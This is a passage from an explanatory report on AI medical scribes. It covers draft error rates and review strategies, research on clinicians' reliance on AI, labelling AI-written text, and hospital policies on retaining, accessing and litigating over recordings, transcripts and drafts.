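Reading a note is a different task, and these physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label. Still, the results are a reason not to expect clinicians to work out a scribe's error rate from a long series of individual corrections when the hospital can calculate it for them.

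### What to tell them

A hospital that audits drafts against the source could give clinicians a short table like this invented one for medication and social history.

| Lines checked | Notes audited | Wrong lines | Error rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social history, all visits | 400 | 8 of 1,600 | 0.5% (0.3% to 1.0%) |
| Medication, all visits | 400 | 60 of 1,200 | 5% (3.9% to 6.4%) |
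| Medication, cardiology | 20 | 9 of 90 | 10% (5% to 18%) |
| Medication, visits with an interpreter | 12 | 4 of 40 | 10% (4% to 23%) |
| Medication, newest model version | 50 | 3 of 150 | 2% (0.7% to 5.7%) |

The number of notes matters as much as the percentage. The newest version looks better than the average, but its interval includes 5%, so it's too early to tell clinicians they can check its drafts less carefully. The figure for visits with interpreters is a reason to audit more of them. Errors within one note often have a common cause, so the intervals should probably be somewhat wider.

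The figures should be for the product that the clinicians use. Fox and colleagues compared three scribes and found that all three made errors about allergies and medication, which were the largest group. In one note, ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. But only one product left out diagnoses the doctor had stated, while the other two recorded examinations that never took place. A general warning about AI scribes would lead some clinicians to look for the wrong errors.

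The table should also state who or what counted the errors and how they defined an error. In a vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes.

Percentages this small are hard to relate to a day's work. A doctor with 20 visits a day and three medication lines per note can expect about three wrong medication lines a day. With four social-history lines per note, she can expect about two wrong ones a week. These are all error rates for drafts, so reporting them doesn't require a table of individual clinicians' performance.

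### Dividing the reviewing time

Suppose a draft has eight medication lines and eight social-history lines, and the doctor has 96 seconds to review them. She can read a line in 2 seconds and catch 40% of errors, or check it against the source in 10 seconds and catch 90%. As in the table above, 5% of the medication lines and 0.5% of the social-history lines are wrong. An uncorrected medication error does 10 units of harm on average, and an uncorrected social-history error does 1.

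If she gives each section 48 seconds, she can check four of its lines and read the other four. If she puts medication first, she can check all eight medication lines in 80 seconds and read the eight social-history lines in the remaining 16 seconds. Over 100 such notes, there would be 40 medication errors and 4 social-history errors.

| | Equal time | Medication first |
|---|---|---|
| Medication errors missed | 14 | 4 |
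| Social-history errors missed | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Harm (10 × medication + 1 × social history) | 141.4 | 42.4 |

Putting medication first takes no extra time and reduces the harm by 70%, although slightly more social-history errors survive.

To decide which line to check next, we multiply each line's chance of being wrong by the harm an error would do. A medication line with a 0.05 chance of error and a harm score of 10 gets 0.5, while a social-history line with a 0.005 chance and a harm score of 1 gets 0.005. The ratio is 100 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 for the error rates alone.

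The harm an error could cause depends on the line's content as well as its section. "Drinks no alcohol" is social history, but a mistake there could be dangerous before an operation or a new prescription. A hospital could highlight such lines wherever they appear. But highlighting can't draw attention to a line the scribe left out, so clinicians would still need time to consider what is missing.

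### What experiments have found

Telling people how accurate an AI system is doesn't ensure that they use it well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been about 76% accurate in the past. After seeing its answers, they got 49.8% right, far below what they could have expected from always copying it. Adding explanations barely changed accuracy (48.8%) but made participants more confident.

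Showing the AI's confidence in each answer has also had modest effects. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that this confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer, though the quality of the explanation made a considerable difference. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier work in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but didn't by themselves improve the decisions people and AI made together.

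Clinicians can become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians used a display that let them inspect the evidence behind a prediction. Their confidence rose significantly, but their diagnostic accuracy did not. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, but their confidence did not track whether the AI was correct.

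Reviews of the research are somewhat more encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that clinicians' trust appropriately matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. Signals of certainty and feedback on performance were among the influences. Three of those 11 studies also reported problems such as over-reliance.

Links to the source should help in a different way, by making drafts easier to check. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested a summary that let readers click on a sentence to open the matching sentence in the original note. The 46 clinicians and trainees gave it 86 out of 100 for usability, but the study did not measure whether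 they caught more errors. Two of its authors are from the vendor, Abstractive Health.

The software found each match by comparing embeddings and marked a sentence as verified if the similarity was at least 0.70. Embeddings are poor at telling opposites apart, so the software could easily mark "denies chest pain" as verified by a source sentence that reports chest pain, and a link helps only if the clinician opens it and reads the source.

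Links may not save time, either. Physicians who used the summaries in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* did not answer questions about patients significantly faster, although 87.5% said the tool would improve their speed.

The experiment closest to reviewing a scribe's draft is by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*. Their software marks summary sentences that the source may not support, and source sentences that the summary may have wrongly omitted. To choose how suspicious the software should be, they used documents in which a more powerful model had already labelled the errors. For unsupported statements, they chose the setting with the fewest flags that satisfied

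(documents with an unflagged error + 1) ÷ (all documents + 1) ≤ 0.15.

With 350 documents, up to 51 could contain an unflagged error, since 52 ÷ 351 is 14.8%. The guarantee applies only to documents like those used to set it, so a hospital would have to repeat the calculation with its own documents, and its audited drafts would be ideal for this.

Three clinicians then completed 75 reviews, with the flags randomly present or absent, looking for important omissions and editing the summaries.

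| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician found or the software flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The increase to 79.0% includes flags that the clinicians may have ignored. The increase in what they highlighted themselves could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The clinicians edited flagged and unflagged false statements at similar rates, and editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without flags, as measured by an automated check. So the flags showed clinicians more omissions, but there is no good evidence that the final summaries were better.

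The flags could also create a lot of work. For summaries of conversations, the software marked 29% of the source sentences as possible omissions. For long hospital records, it marked over 60%.

None of these experiments used a hospital's stored drafts and edits to give clinicians error rates for their own scribe. The argument for doing so is based on studies of other tasks and on the arithmetic above.

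### Whether a low error rate makes people careless

Publishing the 0.5% figure for social history could plausibly make clinicians stop reading that section. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes earlier research in which a model's stated and observed accuracy affected trust more than its confidence scores did. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that in 10 of 11 studies, clinicians' existing attitudes to AI influenced whether they accepted its recommendations. A good published figure could improve those attitudes.

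However, the participants who knew about the 76% accuracy relied on the AI too little, and Vinas and colleagues found that neither attitudes to AI nor its perceived reliability significantly affected how often physicians gave the drug.

The mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* is inconclusive on this question because it had no comparison group that started without a run of correct suggestions. The radiologists also learned from examples, not from a published rate.

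Clinicians form their own impressions of the draft error rate, so keeping the measured rate secret wouldn't prevent complacency. If 5% of a doctor's medication lines contain errors and she catches 60% of them, she has seen errors in only 3% of the lines, and learning the true rate should make her more careful. Reporting a low average for the whole note is more dangerous, since it can hide a high rate for medication. It would also help to report the errors clinicians missed, for example "60 of 1,200 medication lines were wrong, and clinicians signed 24 of them uncorrected."

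Clinicians may also be right to read the social history less closely and use the time to check doses, as long as the errors they miss cause less harm overall.

A hospital could test this by giving the figures to half of its clinics, chosen at random, and auditing signed notes from both halves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 7% in the share of notes that still contain an error, reviewers would need about 900 notes from each half. At 20 minutes a note, the audit would take 600 hours. Reviewers would actually need more notes than this, because notes from the same clinic resemble one another.

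### Readers who weren't at the visit

A clinician who opens the signed note a year later has no memory of the conversation and usually can't tell which sentences the AI wrote. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that people and software copy, summarise and code signed notes, and that other AI tools use them as input, so small errors can compound. If three later notes copy a false aspirin allergy, the chart appears to contain four independent records of it, although all four come from one mistake.

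*Tracing the Pen*, a perspective article by Nargesi and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* (April 2026), argues that readers should be able to trace which words came from a model and which from a clinician. *The charting front just got louder*, a blog summary of the article, lists several ways to do this:

- a statement in the note or message that AI helped to write it
- tags that the vendor attaches to AI-generated text, as some record systems already do for copied text
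- watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's choice of words
- software that tries to recognise AI-generated text

According to the summary, detection can fail, especially after paraphrasing or editing. Clinicians edit most drafts, and a phrase like "denies chest pain" is probably too short for a detector to tell who wrote it. Tags are more promising because the software attaches them when it writes the text, so nobody has to guess later who wrote it.

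One objection to any label is that a clinician who signs a note takes responsibility for every sentence, just as she would if she had used a template or a typist. A label could make readers think she stands behind some sentences less than others, or give her an excuse when one is wrong. The review *Artificial intelligence in primary care* lists uncertain authorship and blurred accountability among the things that may undermine trust in AI-written text, and a label could reduce or worsen either problem.

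The objection is right about responsibility, but a signature doesn't show that anyone checked a particular sentence. In the Biro simulation, each planted error was missed by most of the physicians in the replies they sent. A later reader deciding whether to ask again about an allergy has good reason to want to know that the sentence about it came from a draft and nobody changed it.

A bare "written by AI" label would be of little use to that reader because, as *When fluency outpaces provenance* observes, it provides little evidence about accuracy. The paper recommends also keeping a record of corrections and the reasons for them. In the invented visit, "reports chest pain" began as AI text, but the doctor corrected it, so it may be the most carefully checked sentence in the note. A sentence she typed from memory would carry no label and could be wrong.

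With an audit trail, the record system could mark each sentence as unchanged from the AI draft, edited, or typed by the clinician, whose signature would still cover the whole note. If most notes begin as drafts, readers would soon ignore marks on every line, so it would be better to show them only when a reader selects a sentence, along with a link to the source if it still exists. Other software should always receive the marks, so that it doesn't treat four copies of one drafted sentence as four independent findings.

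## How long to keep drafts, and who may see them

A link from a sentence in the note to its source works only while the hospital or vendor still has the source. Many hospitals and vendors delete it within days or weeks, sometimes along with the draft, and they have reasons for doing so. A recording can contain a patient's account of her drinking, marriage or mental health, and it can become evidence against the doctor in a lawsuit. A log of edits lets managers see how each doctor works. But once both the source and the draft are gone, nobody can find out how an error got into the signed note, even when the answer would help the patient or clear the doctor.

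### What hospitals and vendors keep now

Most US institutions, and perhaps all, delete scribe transcripts once the doctor has finalised the note, according to IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a prostate cancer support group's summary of a *New England Journal of Medicine* article by Goodman and Morgan. Many institutions never receive the audio. Hospitals don't usually publish their policies, so this estimate comes from conversations among colleagues and in research and legal networks, not from a survey. The main motive is fear of malpractice claims, and the transcripts are gone before a patient's lawyer would typically file a suit.

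Vendors' retention settings vary widely. Medscape's *How do I delete a recording in Scribe* says the software automatically deletes visits after 72 hours but doesn't list which files a "visit" includes. Athelas' *Scribe Retention Policy* lets each site choose a period of at least one day, and a nightly clean-up then deletes older audio and transcripts. Heidi's *What is Data Storage in Healthcare?* says the scribe's customers can keep transcripts for 1 to 90 days. Mikata Health's *Data Retention* says the default is to keep notes and transcripts for as long as the customer uses the product. Mikata allows deletion after one day but warns that this will limit its ability to troubleshoot.

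One vendor cites HIPAA, the US health privacy law, to justify short retention periods. Soni's *Data Retention in Aura AI Scribe* gives periods of 21 to 90 days and refers to HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard. That standard limits how much patient information an organisation uses or discloses, but it sets no deadline for deletion. According to a legal overview of AI scribes on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, HIPAA sets no retention period for patient information. State laws set the periods for medical records, but HIPAA does require organisations to keep certain compliance documents for six years.

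With a 72-hour limit, the doctor in the invented chest-pain visit would have had only her own memory or the patient's to rely on when she amended the note two weeks later.

Deleting only the audio also causes problems. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that Nabla, whose medical scribe used OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, erased the original recordings for data safety. Researchers had found that Whisper sometimes adds sentences nobody spoke, which a reviewer cannot detect without the audio.

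UCSF Health deletes recordings within 30 days and tells patients that it uses them only to write notes, not for research or training. An audit that compares signed notes with the audio would be hard to reconcile with that promise, even though it is meant to protect patients. A hospital that plans such audits should mention them in its notice from the start. UCSF Health also generally forbids patients to make their own recordings. Elsewhere, more patients are recording their visits, according to IPCSG. If a patient and a hospital disagree about what was said, a hospital that has deleted its transcript will have nothing to compare with the patient's version.

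### Keeping drafts out of the chart

Epstein Becker Green, a US law firm, describes how two of its lawyers would sort the material that clinical AI produces. One of them, Alaap Shah, proposes three categories:

| Category | How to keep it | In the invented visit |
|---|---|---|
| Content that a clinician has reviewed | In the medical record | The signed note, with "reports chest pain" |
| Drafts and advisory content | Under a retention policy | The draft, with "denies chest pain" |
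| System logs and confidence scores | In technical governance files, outside the note | The model version and the times |

His colleague James Flynn would ask whether an AI output materially informed or documented a clinical decision. Flynn accepts that prompts and confidence scores may be useful in an audit, but he warns that keeping too much also creates risk in litigation. "Excess AI artifacts muddy that narrative," he says, referring to the account a clean note gives.

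Keeping drafts out of the chart helps the next doctor, who won't read a draft's "denies chest pain" by mistake. It does much less to reduce legal exposure, because a court can order a hospital to hand over relevant files wherever they are stored. Flynn's warning is therefore mainly a reason to limit how long the hospital keeps drafts. Shah wants a separate AI repository partly to show that the hospital managed its risks responsibly, which requires the files to still exist when somebody asks for them. The proposal leaves the hospital to decide how many days to keep drafts.

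It also leaves open where to store the doctor's edits. They should stay with the drafts, under the same restrictions, because an edit such as "Father had a heart attack at 50" contains the patient's medical history. Edits could be mistaken for system logs, but the people who maintain technical files have no need to read that history.

Classification also affects what patients can request. HIPAA gives them the right to see their "designated record set" and request amendments. The set includes medical and billing records and anything else a provider uses to make decisions about the patient. According to the Mondaq overview, it excludes drafts and duplicates, but the status of a recording or transcript can be ambiguous until the doctor writes the official note. If she leaves the note unfinished for a week and a colleague treats the patient using the transcript, the transcript has arguably become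 part of the set. Thompson Coburn's *Compliance Considerations and Practical Guidance for Deploying AI Scribes in Healthcare* advises hospitals to specify in their policies whether audio and draft transcripts belong to the set.

In August 2026, a Washington state court ruled in *Raphael v. Mantei* that a clinic could withhold an AI scribe's recording from a patient. Henry reports in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* that the patient wanted the recording of a telehealth visit that ended with the doctor withdrawing from her care. State law lets a provider refuse access to information it compiled and uses "solely" for litigation, quality assurance, peer review or administrative purposes. The judge decided that helping a doctor prepare the written record was an administrative purpose.

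The American Medical Association, which published Henry's article, supported the clinic in court. It argued that recordings are like dictation or handwritten notes and that all such aids should be protected from discovery in lawsuits. But the ruling applied the state's law on access to records, and other courts don't have to follow a trial court's decision. The word "solely" could also matter in later cases, because quality assurance is an exempt purpose but training a vendor's model isn't. A clinic that lets a vendor train on its recordings may therefore find the exemption harder to claim.

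### Logging access and keeping text

Most rules on audit logs concern who did what in a computer system, so a hospital can satisfy them without keeping any drafts.

| Rule | What it covers | Does it require the draft's text? |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | Activity in systems that hold electronic patient information | No |
| US certification criteria | Audit events, audit reports and protection from tampering | No |
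| State laws on medical records | The medical record | Only if the draft counts as part of it |
| EU AI Act | Events in the operation of high-risk AI systems | Not expressly |
| Duty to preserve evidence | Material relevant to a lawsuit | Yes, if the draft is relevant and still exists |

The HIPAA Security Rule requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic patient information. An access log can do this without storing any of the note's text.

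The certification rules for US record systems are more detailed. *Overview and Key Dates* (2024), from ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, lists criteria for auditable events and tamper-resistance, audit reports, and auditing actions on health information. It also requires systems to synchronise their clocks, using any version of a standard internet protocol. Synchronised clocks matter for drafts because the scribe and the record system often keep separate logs. In the invented visit, the draft appeared 64 seconds before the doctor signed. If the scribe's clock ran 90 seconds fast, the combined logs would show her signing the draft 26 seconds before it appeared.

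ONC considered removing these criteria but kept them. In December 2025, it proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, including all 13 on privacy and security, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association objected that this could shift risk and cost from software developers to hospitals. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria and keeps those on privacy and security. It takes effect on 28 December 2026. ONC intends to return to the subject in later rules and could publish its next proposal before the end of 2026, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

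The final rule ends the requirement for model cards. According to National Law Review, ONC found that developers reported little use of this information by clinicians. A hospital that wants it now has to ask for it in the contract. It also has to ask for drafts there, especially since a stand-alone scribe may not be certified software.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, though these duties don't yet apply to medical devices. Medical software is generally high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale, as much diagnostic software does. A scribe that only writes notes may not be high-risk, but one that also suggests diagnoses probably is. EU data protection law also bars hospitals from keeping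 identifiable data for longer than its purpose requires, so possible future use would be a poor reason to store every recording indefinitely. In the UK, NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribing states that software that uses generative AI to summarise conversations is likely to be a medical device.

### When a draft becomes evidence

In a US lawsuit, each side can generally demand material that is relevant, proportionate to the case and not legally privileged, which can include recordings, drafts, edits and logs. Patients' lawyers already request access logs to see whether a doctor changed a note after something went wrong. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes so far, but quotes Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer, who cautions "that doesn't mean there are zero."

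Suppose the woman in the invented visit has a heart attack in late March and complains that nobody acted on her family history. The audit trail would help both sides, because it shows that the doctor corrected one error in the draft but signed a note that omitted her father's heart attack, which was in the transcript. If only the signed note survived, with an amendment dated 17 March, her lawyer could suggest that the doctor had learned of the family history on 3 March and ignored it, or had invented an excuse afterwards. The trail supports the explanation that the scribe left it out and the doctor didn't notice.

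No one knows whether audit trails help doctors more often than they hurt them. A hospital's lawyers may reasonably worry about keeping thousands of drafts with obvious mistakes that would look bad in court. But clinicians are responsible for the signed note even if a machine wrote it, so deleting the draft still leaves them liable for any error in the note. It also removes evidence of where the error came from, which the hospital might need for a claim against the vendor.

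Drafts can also matter in billing disputes. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* warns that AI-written text that nobody properly reviewed could support an inaccurate bill. The provider might then have to repay the money or face scrutiny under the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the government. Records of review would help show that the provider supervised the software.

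A hospital can usually delete material on a regular schedule if no other law requires it to keep it. But once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to impose a litigation hold, which suspends deletion of anything relevant. If the woman complains on 28 March and the scribe deletes recordings after 30 days, the hospital has until 2 April to save the recording of the 3 March visit. The person who receives the complaint has to know that the recording exists, and someone has to be able to exempt that visit from the nightly deletion. Soni explains that Aura's deletion extends to encrypted backups, so the vendor couldn't restore a recording that the hospital had forgotten to save.

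Losing the evidence after that point can damage a party's case. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information for a lawsuit and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order whatever is needed to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion. If the party meant to keep the evidence from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it. Most malpractice cases are in state courts, where the rules may differ.

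Deleting drafts selectively is especially risky. A hospital can explain a policy of deleting every draft after two years, but it would have trouble explaining why it deleted only those with serious errors.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies reports of errors. It doesn't protect the medical record or other original patient records. An audit report explaining why the scribe reversed eight symptoms could therefore be protected if the hospital prepared it for such an organisation. The eight drafts probably wouldn't be, since the scribe produced them during ordinary care, and sending copies to the organisation doesn't protect the originals. State peer review laws may add some protection, but their scope varies.

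According to IPCSG, Goodman and Morgan suggest that transcripts used strictly for quality improvement may be shielded from discovery. For identifiable transcripts that researchers could also use, they suggest new legislation, such as a safe harbour or a "blackout" period during which malpractice lawyers couldn't obtain them. Hospitals would then have less reason to delete the transcripts, but an injured patient might be unable to use the best evidence of what she told her doctor. A narrower law could protect the catch rates and audit findings while still letting a patient obtain the recording of her own visit.

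### What patients have agreed to

A patient who agrees to have a visit recorded doesn't necessarily agree to every later use of the recording. She may be happy for software to write her note but not for a vendor to train a model on her description of a miscarriage. The hospital should therefore describe note-writing, quality checks, model training and research separately, and let patients refuse training or research without losing access to care.

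More than a dozen US states require everyone in a conversation to agree to being recorded, including a daughter who came to interpret, according to the Mondaq overview. Some tools keep recording when a call is on mute or after one participant has hung up. Foley & Lardner note that some states require therapists to get consent both on the recording and in writing before using AI to record a session.

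A patient may also change her mind about being recorded partway through a visit, and the hospital then has to decide what to do with the existing recording. A sensible default would be to delete the audio, the transcript and any draft, and to log only that a run started and that the patient stopped it. If the doctor had already relied on part of the recording, or a lawsuit seemed likely, the hospital would need legal advice before deleting anything.

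Patients often don't know how data from their visits is used later. Health reporter Darius Tahir, cited in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, explains that once companies have de-identified data from a visit, they may use it to improve their software without telling the patient. According to IPCSG, some AI companies keep de-identified transcripts and audio to build future products while the hospitals delete their own copies. The contract should define who controls the recordings and drafts and what the vendor may do with them, as Foley & Lardner advise.

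The standard HIPAA method for de-identifying a patient's visit requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, not just her name. These include exact dates and voice prints, so the original audio can't go into the de-identified set. If the hospital de-identifies the transcript, draft and signed version together, reviewers can still compare them and calculate a catch rate, but they can't warn the patient if they find a wrong dose in her note. De-identification is therefore better suited to drafts old enough that the hospital has had time to find and correct errors. Reviewers should also check the text for stories that identify someone without a name, such as an injury that was in the local news.

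Deleting a draft from storage doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, and retraining the model without that draft may be too expensive. Patients therefore have to be able to opt out before training starts.

Even if a hospital has good access rules, privacy depends on how well the vendor secures its copy. Ontario's Auditor General reviewed 20 approved scribe vendors and found that five had not submitted the threat and privacy assessments the province had asked for, according to a Mondaq article about her report. Eleven had provided no outside audit report or security certification, and there was no evidence that patient data stayed in Canada.

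### Judging clinicians by their edits

An audit trail shows how long each doctor had a draft open, how much she changed and which errors she missed. A hospital could use this to help her check drafts, but a manager could also use it to rank her.

Edit counts are a bad basis for ranking clinicians, because their editing styles differ and some drafts need no edits. The counts are also easy to change. If a hospital sets a target of 5% edited, a busy doctor can meet it by swapping a few words for synonyms, without checking a single dose. Those edits would also make the training data worse. A target for reading time would be no better, since a doctor could leave the note open without reading it.

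Counting the errors that remain after signing is fairer but takes a lot of reviewing. Suppose reviewers check 20 signed notes from each of 200 doctors, and the hospital investigates any doctor with errors in three or more. If every doctor leaves an error in 4% of notes, each has about a 4.4% chance of reaching three, so chance alone would lead to about nine investigations. A doctor who leaves errors in 8% of notes has only a 21% chance of reaching three, so the hospital would probably miss her.

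Some clinicians also fear that employers will use scribes to set workloads. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente, told HealthDay he worries that managers will schedule more patients because the software is supposed to save time. Managers could use a log of edits to argue that notes take less time, while clinicians like Boyer could use it to show how long they spend correcting them. The hospital should agree with clinicians beforehand whether it may use the data for scheduling, and give them access to the same figures.

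A complete ban on identifying individual doctors would go too far. If a doctor signs every draft within two seconds for months and several patients receive wrong doses, the hospital has to act. Foley & Lardner point out that an organisation may later need to show that it didn't let unreviewed automation replace trained judgement. A reasonable compromise is to give each doctor her own figures, give managers only group figures, and require a written reason before anyone opens a named doctor's drafts. The system should log who looks at her data. Any disciplinary decision should be based on a comparison of her notes with their sources by someone who knows her specialty.

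Ontario's Auditor General found that doctors didn't have to confirm in the scribe software that they had checked the note. Adding a confirmation button would remind them of their responsibility and create a record for each note. But a doctor could press the button without reading the note, so the hospital would still have to audit the notes.

### A sample retention schedule

A hospital can set each retention period by asking what it could no longer do after deleting the record. Audio is the most sensitive material and the hardest to de-identify, so it should have the shortest period. Keeping it for thirty days covers the two-week delay before the amendment in the invented visit and leaves some time for complaints.

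The hospital has to keep some recordings longer for random audits, but it doesn't have to keep all of them until the audit begins, because the software can select the sample when doctors sign their notes, without telling them which ones it chose. If reviewers also want to re-check some of last year's notes to see whether their own standard has changed, the hospital has to keep those recordings for about 15 months.

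Suppose a hospital has 2,000 scribed visits a day. If it kept every recording for 15 months, it would hold about 912,000 at any time. If it instead kept every recording for 30 days, and kept for the full 15 months only a random sample of 400 per quarter and the 1% of visits that a rule flags as risky, it would hold about 71,000. A data breach would expose over 90% fewer conversations, and the hospital could still run its audits.

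Some faults take months to notice, as with the new blood-test kit in Israel, so six months is a reasonable time to keep transcripts. Drafts and edits are needed for longer, to compare those from a new version of the software with those from the same season in the previous year, and to find every note that a faulty version produced.

The schedule below is an illustration, not legal advice.

| Record | Main purpose | Keep for | Who may see it |
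|---|---|---|---|
| All audio | Check what people said | 30 days | The treating clinician; reviewers with a logged reason |
| Audio and transcripts of sampled and flagged visits | Audit the notes and check the reviewers' consistency | 15 months | The audit team |
| Other transcripts | Trace errors to their cause | 6 months | The treating clinician; the audit team; vendor staff investigating a specific fault |
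| Drafts, edits and reasons | Calculate catch rates and find notes affected by a faulty version | 2 years, then delete or de-identify | The clinician who signed; the audit team; the vendor, within the contract |
| Signed notes and amendments | Care for the patient | As long as the law on medical records requires | Anyone entitled to see the medical record |
| Versions, times and fingerprints, without patient text | Show how the note came about | As long as the signed note | Privacy and audit staff |
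| Figures on named clinicians | Give feedback | 1 year | The clinician; peer reviewers with a written reason |
| Consent forms, retention policies and vendor contracts | Show which rules applied | At least 6 years | Privacy and legal staff |
| Anything under a litigation hold | Preserve evidence | Until the hospital's lawyers end the hold | People whom the lawyers authorise |

A hospital should handle patients' requests for access under the law that applies to each record, and it can choose to share more than the law requires. A therapy clinic might delete its audio after a week and accept that it can investigate fewer errors. A hospital trying out a new scribe might keep all its audio for three months, tell patients so, and shorten the period after the pilot.

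The retention periods have to apply to the vendor's copies and to backups. Before relying on the schedule, the hospital should test it on made-up visits. It can put one visit on hold, let the others expire, and ask the vendor to retrieve them all. The vendor should be able to produce only the visit on hold.
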